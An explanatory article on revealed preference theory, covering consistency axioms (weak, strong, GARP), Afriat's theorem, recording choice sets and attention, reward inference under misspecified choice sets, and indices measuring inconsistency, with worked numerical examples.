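# Inferring preferences from choices: from one person's purchases to the preferences of a population

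## What a choice from affordable options reveals

Revealed preference is an approach in economics that infers what people prefer from what they choose. If a shopper buys one basket of groceries when she could have bought another for the same money, that is some evidence that she prefers the first. The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the approach in 1938 for consumers facing prices. The same reasoning applies to anyone who picks from a known list, such as a family choosing a school or a reader choosing the better of two texts. Often the question is about a whole population, and answering it from one shopper's choice takes several further steps, each with its own assumptions.

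### Options, budgets and preferences

A person's choice set is all the options open to them at the moment of choice. In consumer theory, each option is a bundle, which lists a quantity of each good. If the goods are loaves of bread and pints of milk, (4,2) means four loaves and two pints. The choice set is then every bundle the person can afford at current prices, and economists call it the budget set. If a loaf costs 2 and a pint costs 1, a person with 10 to spend can just afford (4,2), which costs 2×4 + 1×2 = 10, but not (5,1), which costs 11.

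A preference compares options, as when Ana prefers tea to coffee. Simply liking tea is not a preference, because it involves no comparison. Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. They also assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, ranks tea at least as high as water. Real people can violate both assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates a failure of transitivity with 1,000 cups of coffee, the first unsweetened and each of the others with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste a difference of one grain, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains.

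A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Only the order of the numbers matters, so any other numbers in the same order represent the person's preferences equally well. If Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we can assign them 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 2 and 1. The gap between tea and coffee equals the gap between coffee and water in the first set but is 998 times as large in the second, so the numbers don't show whether she prefers tea to coffee more strongly than coffee to water.

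In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands traces utility theory to the 1870s, when economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras took utility to be an amount of felt pleasure. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure such amounts, and by the middle of the twentieth century the standard theory kept only the order in which a person ranks options. The same revision rejected comparisons of utility between people as a basis for judging welfare, which makes it harder to say what a group prefers.

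### Samuelson's idea and the weak axiom

Even a preference ordering cannot be observed directly. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled that utility theory before the mid-1930s was close to circular. Economists insisted that people maximise utility and, when asked what utility was, answered that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Without utility, that argument reduces to "people do what they do", in Samuelson's words. He wanted a hypothesis that observed prices and quantities could refute.

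In his proposal, if someone buys bundle x when they could also have afforded bundle y, then x is revealed preferred to y. One purchase yields many such comparisons. A person with 10 to spend at prices (2,1) who buys (4,2) reveals a preference for it over (2,4), which would have cost 8, over (3,3) at 9, over (0,10) at 10, and over every other bundle costing 10 or less. The observer needs to know only the prices, the quantities and the budget.

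According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. This is sometimes possible. Suppose a person with 10 to spend buys (4,2) at prices (2,1). Prices then change to (1,2), and she buys (6,2) with the same budget. Her old bundle would now cost only 8, so she could have bought it again but chose something else. If her tastes have stayed the same, she is better off than before.

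All this depends on the comparisons not contradicting one another. Samuelson's condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out the simplest contradiction: if x is revealed preferred to y, then y is never revealed preferred to x. In symbols, write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. Suppose a person buys x at prices p and a different bundle y at prices q. Then

if p·y ≤ p·x, it must be that q·x > q·y.

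If y was affordable when the person bought x, x must have been out of reach when the person bought y.

A man with 10 to spend at prices (2,1) buys (4,2), though (2,4) would have cost 2×2 + 1×4 = 8. Later, with 10 to spend at prices (1,2), he buys (2,4), though (4,2) would have cost 1×4 + 2×2 = 8. These choices break the axiom. The first implies that he prefers (4,2) to (2,4) and the second implies the reverse, so no single ranking produces both. Samuelson wrote the test as two ratios, one for each purchase, of the cost of the rejected bundle to the cost of the chosen one. The two ratios cannot both be below 1 for someone who maximises utility, but here both are 8/10.

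Indifference between the two bundles does not explain his choices. Someone indifferent between them might pick either if they cost the same, but both times the bundle he passed over was cheaper. On the first occasion he could have bought (2,4) and spent the remaining 2 on another unit of the first good. If he was indifferent between the bundles and wanted more of that good, he would have preferred the resulting (3,4) to either of them. He could also have bought the same two bundles for 16 instead of 20 by buying each on the day it was cheaper. He may have done otherwise because his tastes changed between the two days, because he made a mistake, or because he was shopping for someone else the second time.

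The axiom applies to any set of options, with or without prices. It requires that a person who picks X from a set containing Y never picks Y and rejects X from another set containing both. This general form has plausible counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest, Erna, who goes without dessert rather than take the last apple in the bowl, but takes the apple when the bowl also holds an orange. Erna violates the axiom, yet her preferences seem reasonable. Taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two, and an observer who records the option as "apple" both times misses this difference.

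### Houthakker and chains of purchases

A person can pass the weak axiom on every pair of purchases and still have no coherent ranking. Take three goods, and a woman who spends 4 on each of three occasions:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1,1) | A = (1,2,0) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| (1,2,1) | B = (0,1,2) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| (1,1,2) | C = (2,0,1) | 3 | 5 | 4 |

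When she bought A she could have afforded B but not C, so A is revealed preferred to B. By the same reasoning, B is revealed preferred to C, and C to A. No two of these purchases contradict each other, but the three preferences form a cycle, and no utility function can give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

The Dutch-American economist Hendrik Houthakker dealt with this case in 1950. His strong axiom forbids any chain of revealed preferences that leads back to its start. For purchases x₁, x₂, …, xₙ at prices p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, with x₁ and xₙ different:

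if p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂, p₂·x₂ ≥ p₂·x₃, and so on up to pₙ₋₁·xₙ₋₁ ≥ pₙ₋₁·xₙ, then pₙ·xₙ < pₙ·x₁.

With only two purchases, the strong axiom is the same as the weak axiom. Samuelson guessed that a condition on chains would guarantee a coherent ranking behind a consumer's demand, but he could not prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and left it out of his published paper. Houthakker proved it at the age of 26 (Taylor, 2024, *Hendrik S. Houthakker (1924–2008)*), which tied revealed preference to the standard theory of demand. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes the strong axiom as the most demanding test of utility maximisation that choices can supply. It adds that Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed an observer who knows what the person would buy at every possible combination of prices and income. Real records hold a limited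 number of purchases, and Afriat's theorem of 1967 covers this case with a slightly looser axiom, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

The circle above can arise only with at least three goods. With two, any purchases that pass the weak axiom also pass the strong one, a result that Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2018), in *Transitivity of preferences*, trace to a formal statement by Rose in 1958. The circle also requires that some choices go unobserved. If someone could offer the woman A, B and C side by side, whichever she picked would contradict one of her earlier choices and violate the weak axiom. Picking A, for instance, would put A above C, the reverse of her third purchase. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* states the general theorem that, when there are finitely many options and the observer knows the choice from every possible set of them, choices satisfy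 the weak axiom exactly when some preference ranking could have produced them. But social scientists cannot observe choices from every relevant set, as Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022) point out in *Supplement to Preferences*, so they need the condition on chains.

The best-known argument against circular preferences is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays again to exchange C for B, and pays a third time to get A back. She now has the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will keep paying to swap however much she has already paid, and a critic can reasonably deny that.

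### What one choice leaves open

The single purchase of (4,2) at prices (2,1) does not show how strongly the buyer prefers (4,2) to the rejected bundles. The buyer may have hesitated between (4,2) and (3,3) or dismissed (3,3) immediately, and the record would be the same. The purchase also does not show how the buyer ranks the rejected bundles against each other. The observer knows only that the buyer chose (4,2) over both (3,3) and (2,4).

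The purchase also doesn't show how the buyer ranks (4,2) against bundles outside the budget. Anyone who assumes that more is better will place (4,3), which would have cost 11, above (4,2), but that ranking comes from the assumption, not the purchase. The same assumption can't rank (2,7), which also costs 11, against (4,2), because (2,7) has less of one good and more of the other. Choices at other prices fill in some of the missing rankings, though seldom all of them. Da Silva and Bonini (2026), in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, stress that a finite set of choices can fit more than one coherent ordering.

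The purchase may also have been a mistake. Consistency axioms cannot detect a mistake in a single purchase, because there is no other choice for it to contradict. Samuelson's 1938 paper, on its most radical reading, defines preference by choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", so no purchase could be a mistake. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the idea of a preference as a ranking in the mind seems to dominate again. If that is what a preference is, a choice is only evidence of it, and mistakes, habits and beliefs can make that evidence misleading. For example, a student's choice of degree course reflects both what she wants and what she expects the course to lead to.

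Revealed preferences come from the choices people have made, while stated preferences come from their answers when asked what they prefer. Questions can cover options that nobody can choose yet, but they rely on people's reports about themselves.

### One person, many people, or only totals

So far the observer has watched the same person choose more than once, but many datasets don't track one person's repeated choices. Each family may pick a school only once, and a shop may record its weekly sales but not who bought what. The two contradictory purchases, (4,2) at prices (2,1) and (2,4) at prices (1,2), mean something different in each case.

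The two choices are inconsistent if one person made both, but not if Ana made the first and Ben the second. Ana and Ben may have different tastes, and a single choice from each can't violate the axioms. To learn anything about tastes in general from such data, an analyst has to assume something about how tastes vary from person to person, as random utility models do.

Totals are harder to read. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 10 to spend in each of two weeks, and the shop records only the sums. It sells (8,4) in the first week and (4,8) in the second. Per person that is (4,2) and then (2,4), so the average shopper violates the weak axiom. Yet the following purchases add up to exactly those totals:

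| | Week 1, prices (2,1) | Week 2, prices (1,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (3,4) | (0,5) |
| Ben | (5,0) | (4,3) |
| Total | (8,4) | (4,8) |

Ana bought (3,4) in the first week when (0,5) would have cost her only 5, so she reveals a preference for (3,4). Buying (0,5) in the second week doesn't contradict this, because (3,4) would then have cost 11, more than she had. Ben bought (4,3) in the second week when he could have afforded (5,0) again, so he reveals a preference for (4,3). He couldn't have bought it in the first week, when it would have cost him 11. Each person's choices are therefore consistent, although the
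average of their choices is inconsistent.

Averages can also hide one person's inconsistency. Suppose the man from the earlier example is paired with someone who spends all 10 on whichever good is cheaper, buying (0,10) in the first week and (10,0) in the second. Their average bundles are (2,6) and then (6,2). Each would have cost 14 in the other week, more than the 10 they spend on average, so the averages pass the weak axiom even though the man fails it.

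## Recording what was available as well as what was chosen

A till receipt lists what a shopper bought but not what else was on the shelf. A choice is evidence of a preference only relative to the other options the chooser could have taken, so an analyst needs a record of those too.

### What a usable record holds

Suppose Ana has 10 to spend at a lunch counter and buys soup. A usable record of her choice looks something like this:

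| Option | Price | Attributes | On offer | Within her budget | Taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 6 | hot, vegetarian | yes | yes | yes |
| Pie | 9 | hot, meat | yes | yes | no |
| Salad | 12 | cold, vegetarian | yes | no | no |
| Fish | 8 | hot, fish | sold out | yes | no |
| Nothing | 0 | none | yes | yes | no |

Her choice set is soup, pie and buying nothing. She therefore prefers soup at 6 to pie at 9, and to keeping her money, but we don't know how she ranks soup against salad or fish. The prices matter because she may like pie more than soup, but not enough to pay 3 more for it. The attributes let an analyst apply patterns in many customers' choices to a dish the counter has never sold.

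Buying nothing is called the outside option. Sales data usually omit it, because a customer who leaves without buying gets no receipt. Without a record of these customers, an analyst can estimate how buyers divide between soup and pie, but not how many would buy nothing if both prices rose by 3.

Filling in such a table can take a lot of work. In Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance for older people, a plan's cost to a person depends on which drugs they need. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) calculated expected costs for 79,286 people under each plan in their recorded choice sets, about 12 plans per person. For each person, they took 2,000 others with similar spending the year before and averaged what those people would have paid under each plan. They left out plans with a market share below 1.5% to keep the computation manageable,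 so the record doesn't include every plan that was available.

### Why the rejected options carry the information

Alice orders a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich. If it was the only box with aubergine, she probably likes aubergine. If it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) uses this example to introduce a model of how people infer what others like.

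Their model starts from a rule for how preferences produce choices. An option's utility U is the sum of the utilities of its parts, and the chooser takes option j with probability

exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(Uₙ)].

This is the logit model. Bayes's rule then reverses it, giving the probability of each set of utilities after an observed choice:

P(utilities | choice) = P(choice | utilities) × P(utilities) / P(choice).

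The rejected options affect the inference through both probabilities of the choice. Suppose each kind of sweet has utility 1 with probability 0.6 and utility 2 with probability 0.4. Before any choice, the expected utility of sweet X is 1.40. Seeing someone take X raises it to 1.51 if the alternative was A, and to 1.56 if the alternatives were A and B, but leaves it at 1.40 if X was the only option.

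To test the model, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students a set of 47 cards. Each card showed a choice someone had made from one to five options, and the chosen option always contained an item, X. In the sweets condition, 43 students saw bags of sweets and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. The other 42 saw sets of electric shocks and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a tolerance for X. The top-ranked card in the sweets condition showed a person taking X alone over a bag of four other sweets. A card showing a person taking X and three other sweets over a single sweet ranked much lower, since almost anyone would make that choice.

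The model's ordering had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ordering for sweets and 0.90 for shocks (1 would mean identical orderings), with nothing fitted to their answers. A version that ignored how likely anyone would be to make the same choice did much worse, at −0.51 for sweets. The shock results are less clear, because a rule using a single feature of the cards, such as the number of shocks chosen, matched 21 of 39 students' rankings better than the model did.

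A further experiment, with 160 people online, included a harder comparison. Lee takes a bag of X and A over two other bags of two sweets each, while Rachel takes X alone over two single sweets. Lee gave up more sweets to get X, which suggests he likes it more, but he may have wanted A. Participants leaned towards saying that Rachel likes X more, as the model predicts. The psychologist Darren Newtson had found the same in 1974 but couldn't explain it. All the choosers were hypothetical, so these experiments are evidence about how people draw such inferences but can't show how often the inferences are right.

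### Options out of reach

Of 1,000 people, 400 can afford both A and B, and 300 of them take A. The other 600 can afford only B, so they take B. An analyst who records all 1,000 as facing both options gets a very different answer from one who checks budgets:

| | Took A | Took B | A's share | Log-odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, recorded as facing both | 300 | 700 | 30% | ln(300/700) = −0.85 |
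| The 400 who could afford both | 300 | 100 | 75% | ln(300/100) = +1.10 |

In a logit model with two options, the log-odds of choosing A equal A's utility minus B's. A's estimated utility is therefore lower than B's in the careless record, even though three quarters of the people who had both options chose A. More data wouldn't correct this error, since with a million people in the same proportions the estimated difference would still be −0.85.

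Recording the 600 as having one option fixes this. Someone with one option takes it with probability 1 whatever their tastes, so these people don't affect the estimate.

The error also leads to wrong predictions. If a subsidy made A affordable to everyone without changing what the first 400 pay, we would predict from the careless record that 300 people would take A, and from the corrected one that 750 would. The second prediction assumes that the 600 have the same tastes as the 400, which nothing in the data supports. The 600 are poorer and may well differ in other ways.

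### Options that sold out

Stock-outs produce the same error in a shop where everyone can afford everything. Say 100 customers come in a day, of whom 60 want A and 40 want B. A runs out at noon, after half of them have been served:

| | Bought A | Bought B | Left with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, both in stock | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Afternoon, only B in stock | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Whole day | 30 | 60 | 10 |

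The day's sales alone make B look twice as popular as A. A log of when A ran out would let the analyst analyze the morning separately, when A outsold B by 30 to 20. In the afternoon, with A sold out, B sold 20 more than in the morning. If the afternoon's customers resemble the morning's, about two thirds of those who wanted A bought B instead and the rest left. Few events in ordinary sales data show people's second choices as directly as a stockout does.

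Stock-outs rarely happen at random, though. A shop runs out of ice cream on hot days, when customers want it more than usual, so comparing those days with cooler ones mixes the effect of the stock-out with the effect of the weather.

### Options nobody noticed

A product can be in stock and affordable but play no part in a shopper's choice because the shopper never saw it. Marketing researchers use the term "consideration set" for the options a person weighs up. Without some limit on what a person might overlook, choices reveal nothing about preferences, since they might have picked any option because it was the only one they noticed.

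Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, also assume that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change what else she notices. Suppose she chooses C when D is available, but would choose something else if D were removed. If she had overlooked D, removing it wouldn't have changed her choice. So she noticed D, and since she chose C anyway, she prefers C to D.

They illustrate the rule with a supermarket. A customer ranks four products A, B, C, D from best to worst, but only ever visits the first aisle. What the shop puts there depends on what is in stock:

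| In stock | In the first aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C, D | C |
| A, B, C | B, C | B |
| A, B | A, B | A |
| B, D | D | D |

She prefers B to D, but the usual reading of the last row implies the opposite. The rule of Masatlioglu and colleagues gives the correct order. When D sells out, she switches from C to B, so she prefers C to D. When C sells out as well, she switches from B to A, so she prefers B to C, and therefore B to D. The rule can't rank A, even though A is her favourite.

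The rule applies only when a person's choices reverse. If her choices all satisfy the weak axiom, she might be noticing everything or only what she buys, and we can't use the rule to tell which. The assumption can also fail, because removing one unnoticed box from a crowded shelf might make another easier to see.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use price changes instead of removals. Suppose D is the plan people already have and R is a rival. In standard choice models, if everyone considers every option, raising R's price moves as many people to D as the same rise in D's price moves to R. Inattention can break this symmetry. Suppose only 20% of people compare plans, and half of those choose R, so R's share is 10%. A small rise in R's price moves 1% of the people comparing from R to D, adding 0.2 percentage points to D's share. The same rise in D's price moves 1% of the people comparing from D to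 R, but it also increases the share of people who compare to 21%. R's share becomes 0.21 × 0.51 = 10.7%, a gain of 0.7 points.

The gap between 0.7 and 0.2 comes from the people who woke up. For small price changes, with s for a plan's share, p for its price and μ for the fraction awake,

∂ log μ / ∂p_D = (1/s_R) × (∂s_R/∂p_D − ∂s_D/∂p_R).

In the example, this gives (0.7 − 0.2)/10, or 5%, which matches the rise from 20% to 21%. The formula gives only the change in attention, so to get its level, the analyst must also assume something like everyone paying attention once D becomes expensive enough. The method also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally whichever plan it is spent on, and it can't be used to detect inattention unrelated to prices or other attributes.

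The researchers first tested the method in a setting where they knew the answer. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and had them make 50 choices from random subsets of ten bookshop goods at random prices, for 7,450 choices in all. Students had to pick a good each time, and each later received one of their chosen goods and the change. The researchers made each good more likely to appear when its price was high.

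An analysis that treated all ten goods as available every time estimated that an extra dollar in price changed a good's utility by −0.054. With the choice sets the students actually saw, the estimate was −0.173. A $5 price rise cuts the odds of choosing a good over another by about 24% on the first estimate and 58% on the second. The students took expensive goods often because they saw them often, so assuming that every good was always available made them look less sensitive to price than they were. Using only choices and prices, the new method gave −0.196 or −0.157, depending on how the researchers fitted it. Both are close to −0.173, but each good appeared independently of the others, as the model assumes, and real attention may not work that way.

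In the Medicare data, 93.7% of people kept the plan they had the year before. If they had all considered every plan, they would have to be willing to pay $1,224 to avoid switching. Allowing for inattention lowers this estimate to $287, with the average person considering 1.97 plans. Nobody observed which plans people considered, so these estimates depend on the model. But the raw data also suggest inattention, because decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to the premium of a person's own plan as to rival plans' premiums.

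### When the choice set is a guess

The same problem arises in robotics when a machine infers a reward function, its version of a utility function, from a person's behavior. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because it is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw a cheaper, fuller packet infers that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

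In a paper first presented at a 2020 workshop, simulated people demonstrated routes across small grids containing lava to a robot whose assumed choice set differed from the real one in various ways. The robot's loss was the reward it missed compared with a robot that knew the real set. The loss was largest, averaging 2.059, when the best route was only in the robot's assumed set and the person had routes the robot didn't know about. It averaged 0.228 when the robot's set also contained all of the person's real routes, and about zero when the two sets only partly overlapped but both contained the best route. In the worst case, the person's route can be the worst one in the robot's set, and the robot concludes that the person was aiming for the lava.

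The 2.059 is a rough average over 24 runs. The median loss was zero and the largest was 24.7, so a few large losses account for most of the average. Freedman and colleagues suggested erring towards a large assumed set, which makes the worst combination less likely.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, built on the workshop paper but gave the opposite advice. Their example is a person steering a robot arm with a joystick who spills most of a cup of coffee despite trying not to. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement infers that they wanted to spill it. If people always choose their best available option, assuming too small a set of options never rules out their true preferences, because the best of five options is also the best of any smaller group that contains it. At worst, the robot assumes a set containing only the choice itself and learns nothing.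 Assuming too large a set can rule out the true preferences, because the best of three options may not be the best of five.

The two recommendations answer different questions, since one rests on average losses over randomly drawn sets and the other on the worst case with error-free choosers. For purchase records the smaller set looks safer.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

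In the affordability example, recording everyone as able to buy A reversed the sign of the estimate. Excluding people whose budgets were uncertain would have left less data and perhaps a less representative sample, but the sign would have been correct if the remaining people had typical tastes.

### Random choice sets and random prices

An experimenter who draws choice sets at random knows what each person could choose and that these options didn't depend on the person's tastes. The analyst still has to use that knowledge. In the Yale data, the choice sets and prices were random, but ignoring the choice sets shrank the estimated price effect by two thirds.

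Random prices address the problem that shops set prices for reasons that can also affect sales, such as a promotion or a quality the analyst can't see. Bray, Stamatopoulos and Sanders (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data does not reproduce experimental price elasticities*, compared random price changes with the shops' usual ones at a Midwestern grocery chain. Over 35 weeks, 82 stores charged 389,890 random prices across 409 products, while 34 other stores served as controls.

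The price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a 1% rise in price, averaged −0.34 for the random prices and −1.97 for the ordinary price changes. A 10% price rise would therefore reduce sales by about 3% according to the first estimate and about 20% according to the second. Bray and colleagues tried to close the gap with adjustments that included controlling for promotions, allowing for longer-term effects and using wholesale prices to isolate changes in cost, but none worked.

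With the experimental elasticity of −0.34, a 10% price rise cuts sales by 3.4% and raises revenue by about 6%, while the shop has to buy less stock. Roemheld, a reviewer of the paper's 2026 version, objected that the estimates imply profit opportunities far above the margins grocers earn. A second, anonymous reviewer suggested that part of the gap might come from the shape of the demand curve the researchers assumed, since a curve that is too rigid can give different elasticities for different sizes of price change.

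## Testing whether one person's choices fit a stable preference

An analyst can use a record of a person's purchases, and the prices at the time, to check whether one unchanging set of tastes could have produced those purchases. The standard test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which loosens Houthakker's strong axiom to allow the person to like two bundles of goods equally.

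### The GARP test step by step

A shopper spends 5 on each of three occasions. She buys X = (0,1,2) at prices (1,3,1), Y = (2,0,1) at prices (1,1,3) and Z = (1,2,0) at prices (3,1,1). The test starts with a table of what every bundle would have cost each time:

| Prices | Bought | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Cost of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3,1) | X | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| (1,1,3) | Y | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| (3,1,1) | Z | 3 | 7 | 5 |

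Next, the analyst reads along each row and marks the revealed preferences. A preference is strict if the rejected bundle cost less than the one bought. She paid 5 for X when Y cost 3, so X is strictly revealed preferred to Y. Likewise, Y is strictly revealed preferred to Z, and Z to X. As with bundles A, B and C in the first section, every pair of purchases passes the weak axiom.

The analyst then extends these preferences along chains. Since X ranks above Y and Y above Z, X also ranks above Z. A computer does this by taking each bundle in turn as the middle link and recording that every bundle ranked above it also ranks above every bundle ranked below it. For 26 purchases this takes 26³ = 17,576 checks, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

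The last step is to look for a chain that leads from one bundle down to another that the person bought when the first was strictly cheaper. Here a chain leads from X down to Z, but she paid 5 for Z when X cost 3, so her choices violate GARP.

If a chain of revealed preferences leads from x₁ to xₙ, GARP requires that pₙ·xₙ ≤ pₙ·x₁. The strong axiom has < instead of ≤, so the two differ only over ties. Someone with 2 to spend at prices (1,1) might buy (2,0) one day and (0,2) the next. These choices violate the strong axiom but not GARP, which allows the person to be indifferent between the two bundles.

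### Afriat's theorem

By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function could have produced it. Strictly increasing means more of any good is better, and concave means, roughly, that additional units of a good add less and less utility.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose the shopper had such a utility function U. When she bought X, she could have afforded Y plus a little more of something, which she would have liked better than Y alone, so U(X) > U(Y). Combining this with the inequalities from the other two purchases gives U(X) > U(X), which is impossible. The argument works only if utility increases with quantity. Otherwise, a constant utility function would fit every possible record, because someone indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

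The other direction is more surprising. The proof looks for two numbers for each purchase t: a utility uₜ, and a positive λₜ that gives the value of an extra unit of money at that moment. For every pair of purchases s and t, they must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

In words, bundle s can be better than bundle t only by as much as the extra money it would have cost was worth. For the shopper, three of these inequalities are

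u_Y ≤ u_X − 2λ_X, u_Z ≤ u_Y − 2λ_Y and u_X ≤ u_Z − 2λ_Z.

Adding the inequalities cancels the utilities and leaves 0 ≤ −2(λ_X + λ_Y + λ_Z), which can't hold when every λ is positive. Without the purchase of Z, u_X = 2, u_Y = 0 and λ_X = λ_Y = 1 satisfy the remaining inequalities.

Any cycle with a strict step leads to the same kind of contradiction, and Afriat showed that the inequalities can be solved whenever there is no such cycle. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) proves this by choosing the numbers one purchase at a time. The numbers then give a utility function for all bundles, including those the person never bought.

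The theorem also shows a limit to what purchases can reveal. If the record fits any preference ranking in which some slightly different bundle is always better, then it also fits a continuous and concave utility function. A finite list of purchases from ordinary budgets therefore cannot show, for example, that a consistent shopper's utility has jumps.

### Measuring the size of a failure

A single slip in a hundred purchases can violate GARP, so economists also measure how far a record is from passing.

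The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), or efficiency index for short. It relaxes the test by counting a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent. The index is the highest e at which the choices pass. Each bundle our shopper rejected cost 3 when she spent 5, so her choices still form a cycle and fail at any e above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, the three comparisons become ties, so the cycle has no strict step and the choices pass. Her index is therefore 0.6, which means a single utility function can explain her purchases only if we allow that she wasted up to 40% of her budget. A computer finds the index by binary search, running the GARP test at each value of e it tries.

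In 2011, Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed measuring how much money a trader could extract from the person. The trader buys Y at the prices at which she bought X, Z at the prices at which she bought Y, and X at the prices at which she bought Z. That costs 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The trader then sells her each bundle for the 5 she was willing to pay, taking 15 in total. The profit is 6, and the money-pump index is 6/15 = 0.4. For a cycle of n purchases, with xₙ₊₁ = x₁, the formula is

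[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − xₙ₊₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + … + pₙ·xₙ].

The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the purchases that satisfies GARP. Dropping any one of the shopper's three purchases breaks the cycle, so her score is 2 out of 3. The index depends only on how many purchases must be dropped, regardless of how much money the inconsistency costs her.

The three indices can rank the same people differently:

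| Choices | Efficiency index | Money-pump index | Largest consistent subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cycle of X, Y and Z | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2 of 3 |
| Houthakker-type cycle from the first section | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 of 3 |
| The man who bought (4,2), then (2,4) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 of 2 |
| (2,2) at prices (1,1), then (4,0) at prices (3,1) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1 of 2 |

In the first three rows, the efficiency and money-pump indices add up to 1 because every step of the cycle wastes the same share of the budget. In the last row, they don't. The person bought (2,2) for 4 when (4,0) also cost 4, then bought (4,0) for 12 when (2,2) cost only 8, wasting a third of the money on the second purchase. But the first comparison was an exact tie, so the slightest reduction in e removes it and breaks the cycle. The efficiency index is therefore 1 even though the choices violate GARP. *Revealed Rationality* (2026)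 also points out this flaw in the index. Echenique and colleagues construct a case in which the efficiency index is 1 while the money-pump index can be arbitrarily close to 1.

A person usually has several cycles, and researchers often report the average money-pump index across them. Someone with one bad violation then gets a lower score, and looks more consistent, if they also commit a few mild ones. Computing the average can also be impractical, since 26 purchases allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Echenique and colleagues looked only at cycles of up to four purchases. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, used random sampling to estimate the average over cycles of every length, and got results close to theirs on the same data.

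### How easily random choices pass

Passing GARP means little if almost anyone would pass. For example, if one budget set lies inside another, no pair of choices that spend the whole budget can contradict each other. A test's power is its chance of detecting someone who isn't maximizing a stable utility function. There are many ways to be inconsistent, so measuring power requires an assumption about how such a person chooses. A common one, which the economist Stephen Bronars used in 1987, is that they choose at random from all the bundles that use up their budget.

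Suppose half the goods in a shop cost 2 and half cost 1, then the prices swap, and a shopper has 10 to spend each time. Her two purchases contradict each other only if she puts at least two thirds of her money into the dearer goods both times. The man who bought (4,2) at prices (2,1) did so, spending 8 of his 10 on the dearer good. If a shopper divides her money at random, with every division equally likely, her chances are:

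| Number of goods | Chance of spending two thirds on the dearer half, once | Chance of passing GARP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 99.6% |

With more goods, dividing the budget at random tends to spread it more evenly between the expensive half and the cheap half, so contradictions become rare.

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that this happens quite generally. Their measure is the share of all possible ways of spending the budgets that satisfy GARP. In their illustration with two budgets and two goods, it is 40/49, or about 0.82. Adding a third good raises it to about 0.95. For K goods and a fixed number of purchases, the share is at least

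1 − C·exp(−cK),

where C is the number of possible cycles and c is a positive constant that depends on how prices vary. The proof assumes that relative prices stay within fixed bounds and keep differing between goods. It doesn't imply that every single added good weakens the test, only that with enough of them almost everything passes.

The test loses much of its ability to detect random choices even with a modest number of goods. In simulations with price variation like that in US grocery data, random choices passed more than 90% of the time with 10 purchases and 9 goods, and 95% of the time with 50 purchases and 20 goods.

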